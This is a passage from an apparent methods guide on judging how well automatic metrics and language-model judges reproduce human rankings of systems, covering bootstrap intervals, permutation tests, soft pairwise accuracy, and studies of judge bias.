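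To resample systems, the tester instead draws five systems with replacement from the five in the study, keeping all of each system's scores, and recalculates the match rate over the resulting pairs. On average, two of the ten pairs will consist of a system and its copy. These pairs have no winner, so the tester should leave them out. The third version resamples both systems and inputs in every round.

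The five-system example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose each system has 100 independent human ratings with a standard deviation of 1, and the metric has scored so many items that scoring more would not noticeably change its averages.

| What is redrawn | What the interval is about | 95% range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | These five systems, on new inputs of the same kind | 80% to 100% |
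| Systems | Other systems of the same kind, on these inputs | 50% to 100% |
| Both | Other systems, on new inputs | 50% to 100% |

The first range never goes below 80% because the only pairs the raters could plausibly reverse are the two the metric already gets wrong. The second range comes from listing all 3,125 possible draws of five systems. Its lower end comes from draws such as A, A, B, B, E, where four of the eight usable pairs compare A with B and the metric gets all four wrong. Redrawing the inputs as well changes the individual results, but with so few systems the range stays the same.

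A developer who plans to use the metric on a new model needs the second or third kind of interval. With thousands of items, the first could be very narrow and still be little help in predicting how the metric would do on a sixth system. Even the third is based on the assumption that the five systems are a random sample from some larger group. If they are all from 2024, the interval can't account for whatever is different about a model from 2026.

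### Why more metric scores cannot replace human ratings

Intervals from real data can be very wide. ROUGE-2 counts the word pairs a summary shares with a reference. Deutsch and colleagues cite a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for its τ with the human raters on SummEval. Those limits correspond to match rates of about 45% and 92%, so ROUGE-2 might be slightly worse than guessing or very good.

Part of that width was avoidable. Testers had averaged the metric's scores over only the 100 summaries per system that people had rated, although the metric could easily score the whole test set. Deutsch and colleagues averaged over all 11,490 articles, which reduced the variance of the metrics' system scores by around 99%, as expected with about 115 times as many articles. When they drew two random sets of 100 articles, a metric's two rankings of the systems typically correlated at a τ of 0.6 to 0.8.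 With sets as large as the full test set, τ was close to 1.

Steadier system averages narrowed the intervals for agreement with human raters by an average of 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm when the bootstrap redrew only inputs. The intervals narrowed by 14% and 12% when it redrew both inputs and systems, and by 1% and 6% when it redrew only systems. Redrawing only systems leaves each system's average unchanged because the inputs stay fixed, so steadier averages can do very little to narrow the intervals. The 51% reduction comes from redrawing only inputs, so it applies to agreement on the same 16 systems.

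Scoring the full test set with the metric is still good practice, because researchers use those scores to compare summarizers. It also reduces a source of false agreement. If the 100 rated articles happen to suit system A, they can raise both its human average and its metric average, and the two will agree partly because they come from the same articles.

Scoring more items with the metric can't make the human averages any steadier. If the metric scores 10,000 independent items per system instead of 100, the standard error of its gap falls to a tenth of its size, but the standard error of the human gap stays the same because it depends only on the human ratings. In the example, raters with 100 ratings per system would still pick B about one time in four when A is truly better.

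The human rankings in the summarization data were indeed the less stable of the two. Two rankings from random draws of 100 rated articles had a τ of at most 0.8 to 0.85, so they ordered at least 7.5% to 10% of the pairs differently. Wei and Jia got a similar result when they used the bootstrap to compare two simulated human studies of the same size, which disagreed on 6.5% of translation pairs and 6.7% of summarization pairs.

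Deutsch and colleagues doubt that collecting more ratings of the same kind would be affordable, since the stability of the human rankings was already levelling off at 100 articles, especially on SummEval. They suggest better training or instructions for annotators. They also recommend that new studies ask people to compare similar systems directly, rather than score a wide range of systems one at a time. Direct comparison seems the better use of money for a tester who needs to tell similar systems apart, although it adds no new systems.

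### Choosing which items people rate

Choosing items more carefully can also reduce the number of human ratings needed. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) do this for language-model judges in *Metric Match*. They score every item with the judge under test and several other language models, then draw 20 random subsets, each as large as the rating budget allows. They calculate how well the judge agrees with the other models on each subset, and people rate only the subset where this agreement is closest to the agreement on all items.

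The method assumes that a subset that misrepresents the judge's agreement with other models will also misrepresent its agreement with people. Unell and colleagues suspect this assumption failed when their method did worse than random choice.

The experiments covered 75 combinations of a judge, a dataset and a quality such as coherence, with 300 human-rated items in each and budgets of 5 to 50 ratings. On average, the method's estimates of the judge's agreement with people had 18.7% less error than estimates from random subsets, or needed 32.5% fewer ratings for the same error. In one medical dataset, the method needed 25 ratings instead of 50, which would save $1,041.67 at five minutes per rating and $500 an hour.

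The benefit is less dependable than those averages suggest. Unell and colleagues ran each combination 40 times. When they averaged the error over the 40 runs, their method beat random choice in 83.8% of cases. But a tester runs the study only once, and in individual runs the method won just 53.8% of the time. With 50 ratings, it won between 46.5% and 52.8% of individual runs, depending on the measure of agreement. Since the method wins barely half the time but has a clearly lower average error, it is probably avoiding some very unrepresentative subsets, which matters most when people can rate only five or ten items.

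*Metric Match* estimates item-level agreement, so it doesn't directly reduce the number of ratings needed for a match rate. The same idea might work for choosing items on which several judges rank the systems as they do on the full set, but this would need testing. The ordinary bootstrap assumes a random sample, so its intervals could be wrong for items chosen this way. Choosing items carefully also can't make up for having too few systems.

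### Testing whether two metrics differ

Two metrics tested on the same pairs are judged against the same human verdicts, including the mistaken ones. Comparing their separate confidence intervals ignores this. Suppose one metric matches the raters on 80% of 1,000 independent pairs and another on 83%. Their 95% intervals, roughly 77.5–82.5% and 80.7–85.3%, overlap. But if the metrics pick different winners in only 50 pairs, and the second is right in 40 of them, luck is a very poor explanation for the gap. If they differ on 330 pairs and the second is right in 180, luck is quite a plausible explanation for the same three-point gap.

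In the five-system example, the rival metric that ranks the systems A, C, B, D, E scores 90%, and the original scores 80%. Both are right on seven of the ten pairs. Only the rival is right on A–B and C–D, and only the original is right on B–C. The rival is therefore right on two of the three pairs where the metrics differ, which is weak evidence that it is better, because three coin flips always split at least that unevenly.

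To make this comparison, the tester changes the bootstrap to calculate both match rates from the same draw in each round and record the difference. Redrawing the five systems gives a 95% range for the difference from 43 points in the original's favour to 50 points in the rival's.

A permutation test instead estimates how often a difference this large would arise if the two metrics were interchangeable. The tester puts both metrics' scores on a common scale, then tosses a coin for each input. On heads, the tester swaps the two metrics' scores for every system's output on that input. The tester then recalculates the two match rates, and repeats the tosses and recalculation many times. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference between the match rates is at least as large as the original difference.

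Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, ran a test of this kind on WMT data from 2022 and 2023. The 2022 English–German data had 14 translation systems, which make 91 pairs, and 21 metrics with match rates from 62.6% to 81.3%. Of the 210 pairs of metrics, 108 differed significantly. Across the six test sets, that share ranged from 46% to 71%. So even at WMT, with professional annotators, much of a ranking of metrics by match rate may depend on the choice of inputs.

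The test swaps scores input by input but keeps the systems the same. A significant result means one metric would probably beat the other again on new inputs to the same 14 systems. With other systems, there would probably be fewer clear winners among the metrics. When Thompson and colleagues removed systems at random, the ranking of metrics by match rate changed.

Shared tasks often use such tests to sort metrics into groups. Starting from the top of the table, every metric gets rank 1 until one differs significantly from at least one metric already in the group. That metric starts rank 2, and so on. Thompson and colleagues repeat the WMT organisers' warning that this can put two metrics in different groups even when the difference between them isn't significant. The last metric in the first group and the first in the second may have almost identical match rates, because the second group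 began when a metric differed significantly from one placed higher in the first.

### Picking the best of many metrics

A tester rarely tries just one metric. Suppose 20 metrics each order the five systems at random and independently of one another. Each has an 11.7% chance of matching the raters on at least 8 pairs, so the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{14}{120}\right)^{20} \approx 92\%$$

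A tester who reports only the best of the 20 will nearly always report a match rate of 80% or more, although none of the metrics measures quality. The chance that at least one matches the raters on all ten pairs is 15%. With ten systems, the chance that the best of the 20 reaches 80% falls to 15%.

The same thing happens when a tester tries 20 prompts for one language-model judge and keeps the most successful one. The prompts will usually produce similar rankings, so they count as fewer than 20 independent attempts, but nobody knows how many fewer.

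One correction is to divide the significance level by the number of metrics, which for 20 metrics lowers it from 5% to 0.25%. With five systems, no metric can pass, because even a perfect order has a 0.8% chance of arising by luck. With ten systems, a metric would need to agree with human raters on at least 38 of 45 pairs, or 84%. The best English–German metric in Thompson and colleagues' data agrees on 74 of 91 pairs, or 81.3%. The chance that any of 21 random metrics would do at least as well is about 2%, which is under 5% even after accounting for the number of metrics. The worst metric agrees on 57 pairs, and a random order would do at least as well about 11% of the time.

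This correction addresses only the claim that a metric beats chance. The top-scoring metric's match rate is still likely to be too high, even among good metrics, because luck was part of why the tester picked it. Retesting the metric on new systems fixes this, but new questions alone may not. If a metric ranks system A first because it rewards long answers, and A is both the best system and the wordiest, the metric will rank A first on new questions too. The error would show only if the test included a bad system that gives long answers or a good one that gives short answers.

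## Allowing for comparisons that are too close to call

A tiny change in a metric's scores can change the match rate, while a much larger one can leave it the same. In the five-system example, the metric wrongly scores A below B, 78 to 80. If A's average rose to 80.1, the match rate would rise from 80% to 90%. If A's average fell to 74.1 instead, the match rate would stay at 80%.

Like Spearman's correlation, the match rate counts a narrow disagreement with the raters the same as a large one. Thompson and colleagues recount that WMT's organisers experimented with "fuzzy ranks" in 2013, a year before they dropped Spearman's. These give each system the average rank of all the systems that the raters couldn't reliably tell apart from it.

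### Two ways to misjudge a difference

A significance test checks whether the difference between two systems' scores is larger than chance in the choice of inputs would easily produce. A tester can run one test on the metric's scores and another on the raters'. Besides picking the wrong winner, the metric can then show a significant difference where the raters' scores show none, or fail to show one where the raters' scores do.

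Mathur and colleagues looked for both errors in 1,362 pairs of systems from WMT 2019. When BLEU put one system significantly ahead by less than 3 points, the raters' scores showed no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. For BLEU leads of 3 to 5 points, the share was about a quarter. When the BLEU scores showed no significant difference, the raters still judged one system better in half of the pairs.

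Raising the BLEU gain required to count as an improvement reduces false alarms but increases misses. If conference reviewers wanted to accept only improvements that people notice, they would have to require a very large gain and would reject many good ideas. Keeping every good idea would mean accepting gains too small to be significant even in BLEU's own scores.

ChrF, ESIM and YiSi-1 made fewer errors than BLEU, and the differences they missed were considerably smaller. But more than half of each metric's errors were common to all five metrics in the study, which Mathur and colleagues attribute to shared biases.

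Some of those shared errors may be errors by the raters. WMT typically collected 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system that year. With 2,000 ratings per system and a standard deviation of 28.8 points (Wei and Jia's figure for the 2019 data), two systems' averages must differ by about 1.8 points out of 100 for the difference to be significant. Many real differences are smaller than that, and a metric that correctly detected one would count as wrong. BLEU's false alarms are therefore probably less common than the raw figures suggest, though how much less common is unknown.

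The Microsoft study allows a similar count. Kocmi and colleagues tested differences in metric scores with the bootstrap and differences in human ratings with the Wilcoxon test. The table, calculated from the study's totals and percentages, compares the results of the two tests for COMET on all 3,344 pairs.

| | COMET's difference significant | COMET's difference not significant |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' difference significant | 1,513 | 204 |
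| Raters' difference not significant | about 650 | about 975 |

For BLEU, the same calculation gives about 625 differences that the raters did not confirm, slightly fewer than for COMET. COMET's advantage here is that it has fewer misses, 204 compared with BLEU's 378. Kocmi and colleagues warn that the two tests differ in their power to detect a difference, so some of these mismatches come from the tests themselves.

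BLEU also scored the worse system higher in 203 of the pairs where the raters found a significant difference between the systems. In those 203 pairs, the worse system led by a median of 1.3 BLEU points, and researchers have long treated a lead of one or two points as reliable.

### Leaving close pairs without a verdict

A tester can choose not to pick a winner when two systems' metric scores are close, which researchers call abstaining. The match rate then covers only the remaining pairs, so the tester also needs to report coverage, the share of all system pairs that remain. In the five-system example, the results depend on how large a difference the tester requires.

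| Metric differences left without a verdict | Coverage | Match rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% |
| 2 or less | 90% | 89% |
| 4 or less | 70% | 100% |
| 10 or less | 30% | 100% |

The last two rows have the same match rate, but under the strictest rule the metric picks a winner in only three pairs, all of which include E, by far the worst system. Almost any metric could reach 100% by picking a winner only in such easy pairs.

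Excluding non-significant differences raised COMET's accuracy on the Microsoft data from 83.4% to 95.1% but reduced its coverage to about 65% of the pairs. COMET's 204 misses made up 17.3% of the excluded pairs, so there were about 1,180 exclusions. The same calculation gives the coverage of other metrics, such as BLEURT and Prism, which are both neural metrics that use a reference.

| Metric | Match rate where it gives a verdict | Coverage | Right verdicts per 100 pairs | Wrong verdicts per 100 pairs |
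|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 95.1% | 65% | 62 | 3 |
| BLEURT | 92.0% | 59% | 54 | 5 |
| Prism | 91.3% | 67% | 61 | 6 |
| BLEU | 83.4% | 59% | 49 | 10 |

BLEURT has a slightly higher match rate than Prism, but Prism picks the raters' winner in seven more pairs out of every hundred and makes only about one more mistake.

Abstaining also discards correct verdicts. Among the roughly 1,180 pairs that COMET's test excluded, COMET's raw scores were higher for the raters' winner in about 730 (62%) and for the other system in about 450. A developer who had to pick one system from such a pair, with no other evidence, would do better to follow COMET than to toss a coin. Abstaining makes more sense when the developer can send the close pairs to human raters or has a sensible default, such as keeping the current model.

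Scoring more items usually increases coverage, because smaller differences become significant, but it can't correct a bias in the metric. The significance test only shows that the metric would probably prefer the same system on new inputs of the same kind.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Soft pairwise accuracy keeps every pair but gives partial credit. Thompson and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether a metric's preference is significant before acting on it, so a good metric should match the raters' confidence as well as their choice. For N systems, they define the measure as

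$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\left|p^{h}_{ij}-p^{m}_{ij}\right|\right)$$

Here $p^{h}_{ij}$ is a p-value from the human scores and $p^{m}_{ij}$ is one from the metric's scores. A value near 0 is strong evidence that system $i$ is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence that $j$ is better, and 0.5 means the scores don't favor either system. For each pair, the formula takes 1 minus the absolute difference between the two p-values, then averages the results over all pairs. Rounding every p-value to 0 or 1 first would give the match rate again.

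The p-values come from a paired permutation test, which works like the test for comparing two metrics, except that each coin toss decides whether to swap the two systems' scores for an input. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference between the systems' averages, $i$ minus $j$, is at least as large as the original difference. Thompson and colleagues used 1,000 rounds.

If system $i$ leads by 10 points and only 1% of the rounds produce a lead that large, the p-value is 0.01. Swapping scores only within an input gives each side exactly one output for every input, so neither side gets more than its share of hard inputs. Because the swaps are random, the p-value varies slightly from run to run.

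Raters score system A 0.1 higher than system B on average. With 100 independent ratings per system and a standard deviation of 1, that difference has a p-value of about 0.24. The credit for this pair then depends on the metric's p-value.

| Metric's p-value | Metric's preference | Soft credit | Match-rate credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Strongly A | 0.77 | 1 |
| 0.24 | Moderately A, like the raters | 1 | 1 |
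| 0.45 | Barely A | 0.79 | 1 |
| 0.55 | Barely B | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 | Strongly B | 0.25 | 0 |

The metric loses 0.10 points instead of a whole point when it switches from barely favoring A to barely favoring B, and it loses much more when it favors B with high confidence.

Now suppose that the metric's p-values are very close to 0 or 1 for all ten pairs. It gets full credit for the eight wide-gap pairs and 0.24 for each of the two it reverses, so its soft accuracy is 85% and its match rate is 80%. A metric with equally extreme p-values that orders every pair correctly has a soft accuracy of 95% and a match rate of 100%. A metric that only barely reverses the two close pairs, with p-values of 0.55 when tested in the direction the raters prefer, has a soft accuracy of 94% and a match rate of 80%.

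### What the extra information buys

Soft pairwise accuracy separates metrics that have the same match rate. Thompson and colleagues' 2022 English–German data had 14 translation systems, so a match rate could take 92 values, about half of them above chance. The 21 metrics took only 11 of these values, and five metrics had the same one. Soft pairwise accuracy gave each metric a different score.

Soft accuracy also found more of the differences between metrics significant, 163 of 210 compared with 108 under the match rate. Across six test sets, the increase ranged from 18% to 51% and averaged 31%. When Thompson and colleagues removed translation systems at random, the ranking of metrics changed less under soft accuracy than under the match rate in every test set. For two strong metrics, soft accuracy also had narrower confidence intervals, which stabilized with fewer items.

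They conclude that the match rate is essentially soft accuracy plus rounding noise. The WMT 2025 results fit this well. Lavie and colleagues calculated both measures for 45 metrics, and the two scores were within one percentage point for 39 of them. The metrics fell into 20 significance groups under soft accuracy and 10 under the match rate. For example, GPT-4.1 (84.9%) and Claude 4 (83.9%) were both in the top group under the match rate, but GPT-4.1 (84.9%) was one group above Claude 4 (83.3%) under soft accuracy.

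Finer distinctions are useful only if they are correct, and the evidence for that is weaker. Thompson and colleagues could show that their measure is steadier and finer, but not that it picks out better metrics, because nobody knows the metrics' true ranking. A very stable measure could still reward the wrong quality. With scores as close as those from 2025, switching from the match rate would rarely change which metric a developer chose.

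### What soft accuracy makes harder

P-values depend on the number of ratings as well as on the systems. The credit for a confident metric would therefore change with the size of the study, even if the raters' averages for A and B stayed the same.

| Ratings per system | Raters' p-value | Credit for confidence in A | Credit for confidence in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
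| 400 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 1,600 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Soft accuracy approaches the match rate as the number of ratings grows. With few ratings, it raises the scores of bad metrics and lowers those of good ones, which makes scores from studies of different sizes difficult to compare.

The number of items that the metric scores also affects its credit. Suppose its p-value for A and B is 0.24 on the 100 rated inputs, the same as the raters'. If the tester ran the metric on 1,000 inputs and the average lead and the spread of scores stayed the same, the p-value would fall to about 0.01. The credit would then fall from 1 to 0.77, even though the metric's scores would give better evidence for the right answer. Scoring the full test set makes a metric's averages steadier, but for soft accuracy the tester should calculate both p-values on the same items.

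Soft accuracy scores a metric by how closely its uncertainty matches the raters' uncertainty. Some of the raters' uncertainty reflects how close the systems are, but some exists only because the study was small, and a metric scores higher for matching both.

This score also differs little between good and useless metrics when all the systems are close. If every pair had a human p-value of 0.24 or 0.76, a metric that was confidently right each time would score 77%. A metric that gave every pair a p-value of 0.5, and so separated no systems, would score 74%. A tester comparing only strong systems should therefore also report the score of an uninformative metric like this one.

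Finally, soft accuracy averages full and partial credit, so a score of 85% can differ from the share of pairs in which the metric picks the raters' winner. Ten pairs would produce that score if eight got full credit and two got 0.25, or if all ten got 0.85. Soft accuracy seems better for ranking many metrics on one dataset, as WMT does. A developer deciding whether to rely on one metric will learn more from its match rate and coverage.

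### Current practice at WMT

WMT kept soft pairwise accuracy as its official measure for whole systems in 2025 and 2026. For individual translations, it used accuracy with tie calibration in 2025. According to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on multilingual translation models that followed the official 2026 procedure, WMT has since replaced this with Pairwise Difference Pearson, the correlation between score differences that *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* proposed. The size of a difference therefore now counts for individual translations too. IWSLT also uses soft pairwise accuracy to compare whole systems in its speech translation track.

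Scores from different years are not directly comparable. ChrF had a soft accuracy of 0.79 in 2025, averaged over the 14 language pairs with references. *Hy-MT3* reports 0.89 for 2026, averaged over eight priority language pairs. The metric had not changed, but in 2026 WMT used different languages and a different rating procedure, and it replaced references translated from scratch with edited or automatically produced ones.

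Lavie and colleagues point out a technical flaw in how WMT applies the measure. To save computing time, the organisers average item scores in every round of the permutation test, but BLEU and chrF do not calculate a system's score that way. The match rate does not need this shortcut. The shortcut's effect was probably small, since BLEU's two results for 2025 differed by only 0.3 percentage points and chrF's by 0.6.

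Another recent paper, *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, examines how WMT's test balances a translation's accuracy against its fluency. Even with partial credit, the tester still has to choose the systems carefully, because soft accuracy is an average over the chosen pairs.

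## Testing language-model judges by the rankings they produce

Many language-model judges choose between two answers instead of giving a score, so a tester has to combine thousands of choices into a winner for each pair of systems or a ranking of all of them. The human ranking used for comparison often comes from Chatbot Arena, where users learn the models' names only after voting (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

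### From verdicts to a ranking

Judges sometimes favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 30% of items, and prefers system A's answer to system B's on 45% of the rest. If A's answer always comes first, A's win rate is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.45 = 61.5%. If the judge sees every item in both orders, each system gets half of the 30%, so A's win rate falls to 46.5% and B wins.

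Testers therefore usually collect two verdicts per item, one for each order of the answers. In Han and Kim's study, a system won an item only if the judge picked its answer in both orders. Any other result counted as a tie, worth half a win to each system. Their five judges gave the same verdict in both orders on 79% to 89% of items.

Win rates are enough to compare two systems, but with more systems they can be misleading, because some systems may have faced harder opponents. Suppose people compared three pairs of systems from the five-system example, casting 100 votes on each pair.

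| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| A, B | 55 for A, 45 for B |
| A, E | 90 for A, 10 for E |
| C, E | 80 for C, 20 for E |

C has the highest win rate at 80%, followed by A at 72.5% and B at 45%. But C was compared only with the weakest system, and B only with the strongest. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each system $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and setting the odds that $i$ beats $j$ at $e^{\theta_i-\theta_j}$. The tester's software finds the strengths that make the observed votes most likely.

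In this example the strengths can reproduce the votes exactly. A's odds against E are 9 to 1 and B's odds against A are 45 to 55, so B's odds against E are 9 × 45/55, or about 7.4 to 1. C's odds against E are 4 to 1. With E's strength set to 0, the logarithms of these odds give strengths of 2.20 for A, 2.00 for B and 1.39 for C. The ranking is A, B, C, E, and the model predicts that B would get 65% of the votes against C, although nobody has compared them. This prediction relies on each system having the same strength against every opponent, which also means the model can't represent a cycle.

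The tester fits one set of strengths to the judge's verdicts and another to the human votes, then compares the resulting rankings using τ or the match rate.

Comparing every pair of systems is expensive. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, count $mn(n-1)$ verdicts for $m$ prompts and $n$ systems when each pair is judged in both orders, which comes to 190,000 for 500 prompts and 20 systems. Scoring each answer on its own takes 10,000 calls to the judge. Comparing 19 of the systems with the twentieth, in both orders, takes 19,000. Several popular benchmarks save money this way, by comparing every system with a fixed reference system.

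### How an accurate judge can rank systems wrongly

The usual case for language-model judges comes from the 2023 MT-Bench study by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. GPT-4 agreed with expert raters on 85% of comparisons without ties, slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other. This figure measures agreement on individual comparisons, and Dorner, Nastl and Hardt point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that the MT-Bench judges still did not consistently reproduce the human ranking of the best models.

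Whether a judge gets the winner right depends on which system benefits from its mistakes. Let $w$ be the share of items on which people prefer A to B. Let $a$ be the judge's rate of agreement on those items, and $c$ its rate of agreement on the items where people prefer B. Ignoring ties, A's win rate under the judge is

$$w_{\text{judge}} = wa + (1-w)(1-c)$$

If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of item, so that $a = c$, this becomes

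$$w_{\text{judge}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2a-1)\left(w-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A judge that is right more than half the time therefore shrinks the better system's lead but never reverses it. The judge in the first section, which agreed with human raters 70% of the time, turned a human win rate of 55% into 52%. Because the lead is smaller, the tester needs more items to have a 95% chance of naming the right winner: about 1,700 judge verdicts, compared with about 270 human votes.

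If the mistakes favour one system, the judge has a bias equal to the share of items it wrongly gives to A minus the share it wrongly gives to B:

$$w_{\text{judge}} - w = (1-w)(1-c) - w(1-a)$$

Collecting more verdicts does not reduce this bias. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with people on a share $r$ of items, its bias can be as large as $1-r$ in either direction. At 85% agreement, the bias could be 15 points, so the judge is certain to pick the right winner only if people prefer one system on more than 65% of items.

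When a judge scores each model separately and agrees with human raters at rate $r$, it is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$. The best models often differ by only a few percentage points, so a guarantee would require an agreement rate above 99% for every model. This bound assumes the worst case, whereas the errors of real judges partly cancel.

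Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge can reverse a ranking completely. Suppose a judge's answers are used as the key for 100 yes/no questions, and 80 of them are right. One model gets the same 80 right and 5 more. The judge marks those 5 wrong because they differ from its own answers, and marks the model's 15 wrong answers right because they match. The model has 85 correct answers but scores 95. A better model that gets the same 80 right and 15 more has 95 correct answers but scores 85.

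A full reversal of the ranking requires the models to be right wherever the judge is right, which is only roughly true in practice. Llama-3 70B answered 79% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When Dorner and colleagues used its answers as the key for ten leading models, the ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse.

Treating all systems equally is enough to protect a ranking when an answer can only be good or bad, but *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that it is not enough when there are three or more levels of quality. For example, suppose a judge always scores answers worth 1 or 3 correctly, but gives answers worth 2 a score of 1 nine times in ten and a score of 3 otherwise. One system's answers are all worth 2. Another system's answers are worth 1 on 60% of items and 3 on the rest, so their true mean is 1.8. The judge gives the first system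 an average of 1.2 and the second 1.8, so it ranks the worse system higher even though it scores both by the same rule.

### Which judges produce good rankings

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) was the first large comparison of judges by the rankings they produce. Ten language models each judged 63 systems' answers to 500 difficult prompts in four ways: a score from 0 to 100, a verbal rating from "very bad" to "very good", the probability of saying "yes" when asked if the answer was good, and a comparison with an older GPT-4 model's answer. Each pairing of model and method counted as a separate judge. Eight reward models, which are trained to score answers, brought the total to 48 judges and about 1.5 million scores.

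Gera and colleagues turned each judge's scores into a ranking of models using means, medians, win rates and Bradley–Terry strengths, then compared these rankings with the Chatbot Arena ranking for hard English prompts. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B with verbal ratings, reached a τ of 0.83, which means it ordered about 91% of model pairs the same way as Chatbot Arena. The tenth-best judge reached 0.78. Several 8-billion-parameter reward models performed about as well as much larger language models.

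These figures make the judges look somewhat better than they are. The top ten shows each language model with whichever of its 16 combinations of judging and averaging methods turned out to score best. The systems also ranged widely in quality, so many of the pairs were easy to rank. However, the Arena voters saw different prompts and answers from the judges, which probably lowered the agreement.

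A judge's place on RewardBench, an item-level benchmark, did not reliably predict how well it ranked systems. Gera and colleagues found two characteristics that helped explain the difference. One was that some judges were more decisive than people. When a system won about 80% of human votes against another, Llama-405B often gave it a win rate above 90%. If the judge favours the right system, this decisiveness reduces the number of verdicts needed to identify the winner. A 95% chance of naming the right winner takes about 65 independent verdicts at a win rate of 60%, but only about 14 at 70%.

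The other characteristic was bias towards particular systems. For each system, they averaged the difference between its win rate under the judge and under human voters, over all its opponents:

$$B_s = \operatorname{mean}_{t}\left[\text{WR}_{\text{judge}}(s,t) - \text{WR}_{\text{human}}(s,t)\right]$$

A decisive judge automatically overrates strong systems and underrates weak ones, so the bias analysis first corrects for decisiveness. Even after this correction, most judges overrated Athene-70B, often putting it first. The voters ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. More decisive judges tended to produce better rankings (correlation 0.55), and judges whose bias varied more between systems tended to produce worse ones (correlation −0.56).

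Gao and colleagues treated an automatic ranking as the result of four choices and varied each separately. Earlier comparisons of popular benchmarks had often changed two at once. For example, Arena Hard and AlpacaEval use different prompts, but Arena Hard's judge also gives a five-point preference instead of a plain choice. Either difference could explain why Arena Hard matches human rankings more closely.

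| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Arena Hard's prompts always gave a closer match with Chatbot Arena than AlpacaEval's |
| Judge | GPT-4-turbo was generally best, but Llama-3.1-70B did well with suitable settings |
| Form of verdict | For the same number of calls, scoring single answers was slightly better for strong judges, and plain choices were much better for weak ones |
| Aggregation | Win rates and Bradley–Terry strengths gave nearly the same rankings from plain choices |

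The five-point preference did worse than the plain choice in almost every case. Gera and colleagues also used five levels in their comparisons, which may explain why they found comparisons less accurate than scores for every judge except GPT-4o.

With a good combination, Llama-3.1-70B reached a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the Arena ranking. But agreement dropped sharply when Gao and colleagues calculated τ only on pairs of systems whose Arena ratings differed by less than a set amount. They also excluded pairs whose 95% confidence intervals overlapped, so noisy votes are unlikely to be the main reason for the drop. Developers who compare versions of one model face close pairs like these.

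### Five judges and 4,000 votes

Han and Kim tested newer judges on the same prompts and answers that the voters saw. They used nine systems and 4,000 votes from 2025 and left out comparisons in which the voter called a tie or said both answers were bad. Before collecting the verdicts, they predicted a median τ above 0.8 despite low item-level agreement, but the median was 0.67.

They measured item-level agreement with Cohen's κ, which adjusts the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

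$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest κ, 0.30, and called a tie on 15% of items. If the voters and the judge both favoured the left and right answers equally often, they would agree on 42.5% of items by chance. A κ of 0.30 would then mean that they agreed on 60% of all items, or about 70% of those where the judge named a winner. By the same calculation, GPT-6 Luna's κ of 0.05 would mean about 54% agreement on the items where it named a winner.

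The last two columns of the table cover the 23 system pairs for which the human votes gave a significant winner. A judge's votes on a pair count as a verdict only if they also gave a win rate significantly different from one half.

| Judge | κ | τ | Verdicts on the 23 clear pairs | Same winner as voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
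| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |

Luna was no better than a coin toss at judging the pairs on which it reached a verdict. However, Han and Kim ran it with its reasoning turned off and can't say how much of the result is due to that setting.

The larger Anthropic models, Opus and Sonnet, matched the voters less well than the smaller Haiku did. They may have given more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but the study did not test this.

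Han and Kim also resampled the verdicts to see how many each judge needed to reproduce the human winner at least 95% of the time. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the 23 clear pairs. With human votes, it took 50 or more on 8 pairs, because individual voters differ. On those 22 pairs, the two judges were probably closer to the average voter than a single voter is. Sonnet failed to reach 95% on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

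Those failures could come from bias or from random mistakes that leave the win rate close to one half. To find out which, Han and Kim simulated judges with the real judges' tie and agreement rates but with disagreements placed at random. Every real judge's τ fell within the simulated range, so with only nine systems, τ can't distinguish a biased judge from one that makes random mistakes.

Grouping the systems by developer did reveal biases. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower a developer's systems scored under each judge than under the voters.

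| Judge | Anthropic systems | Google systems | OpenAI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |

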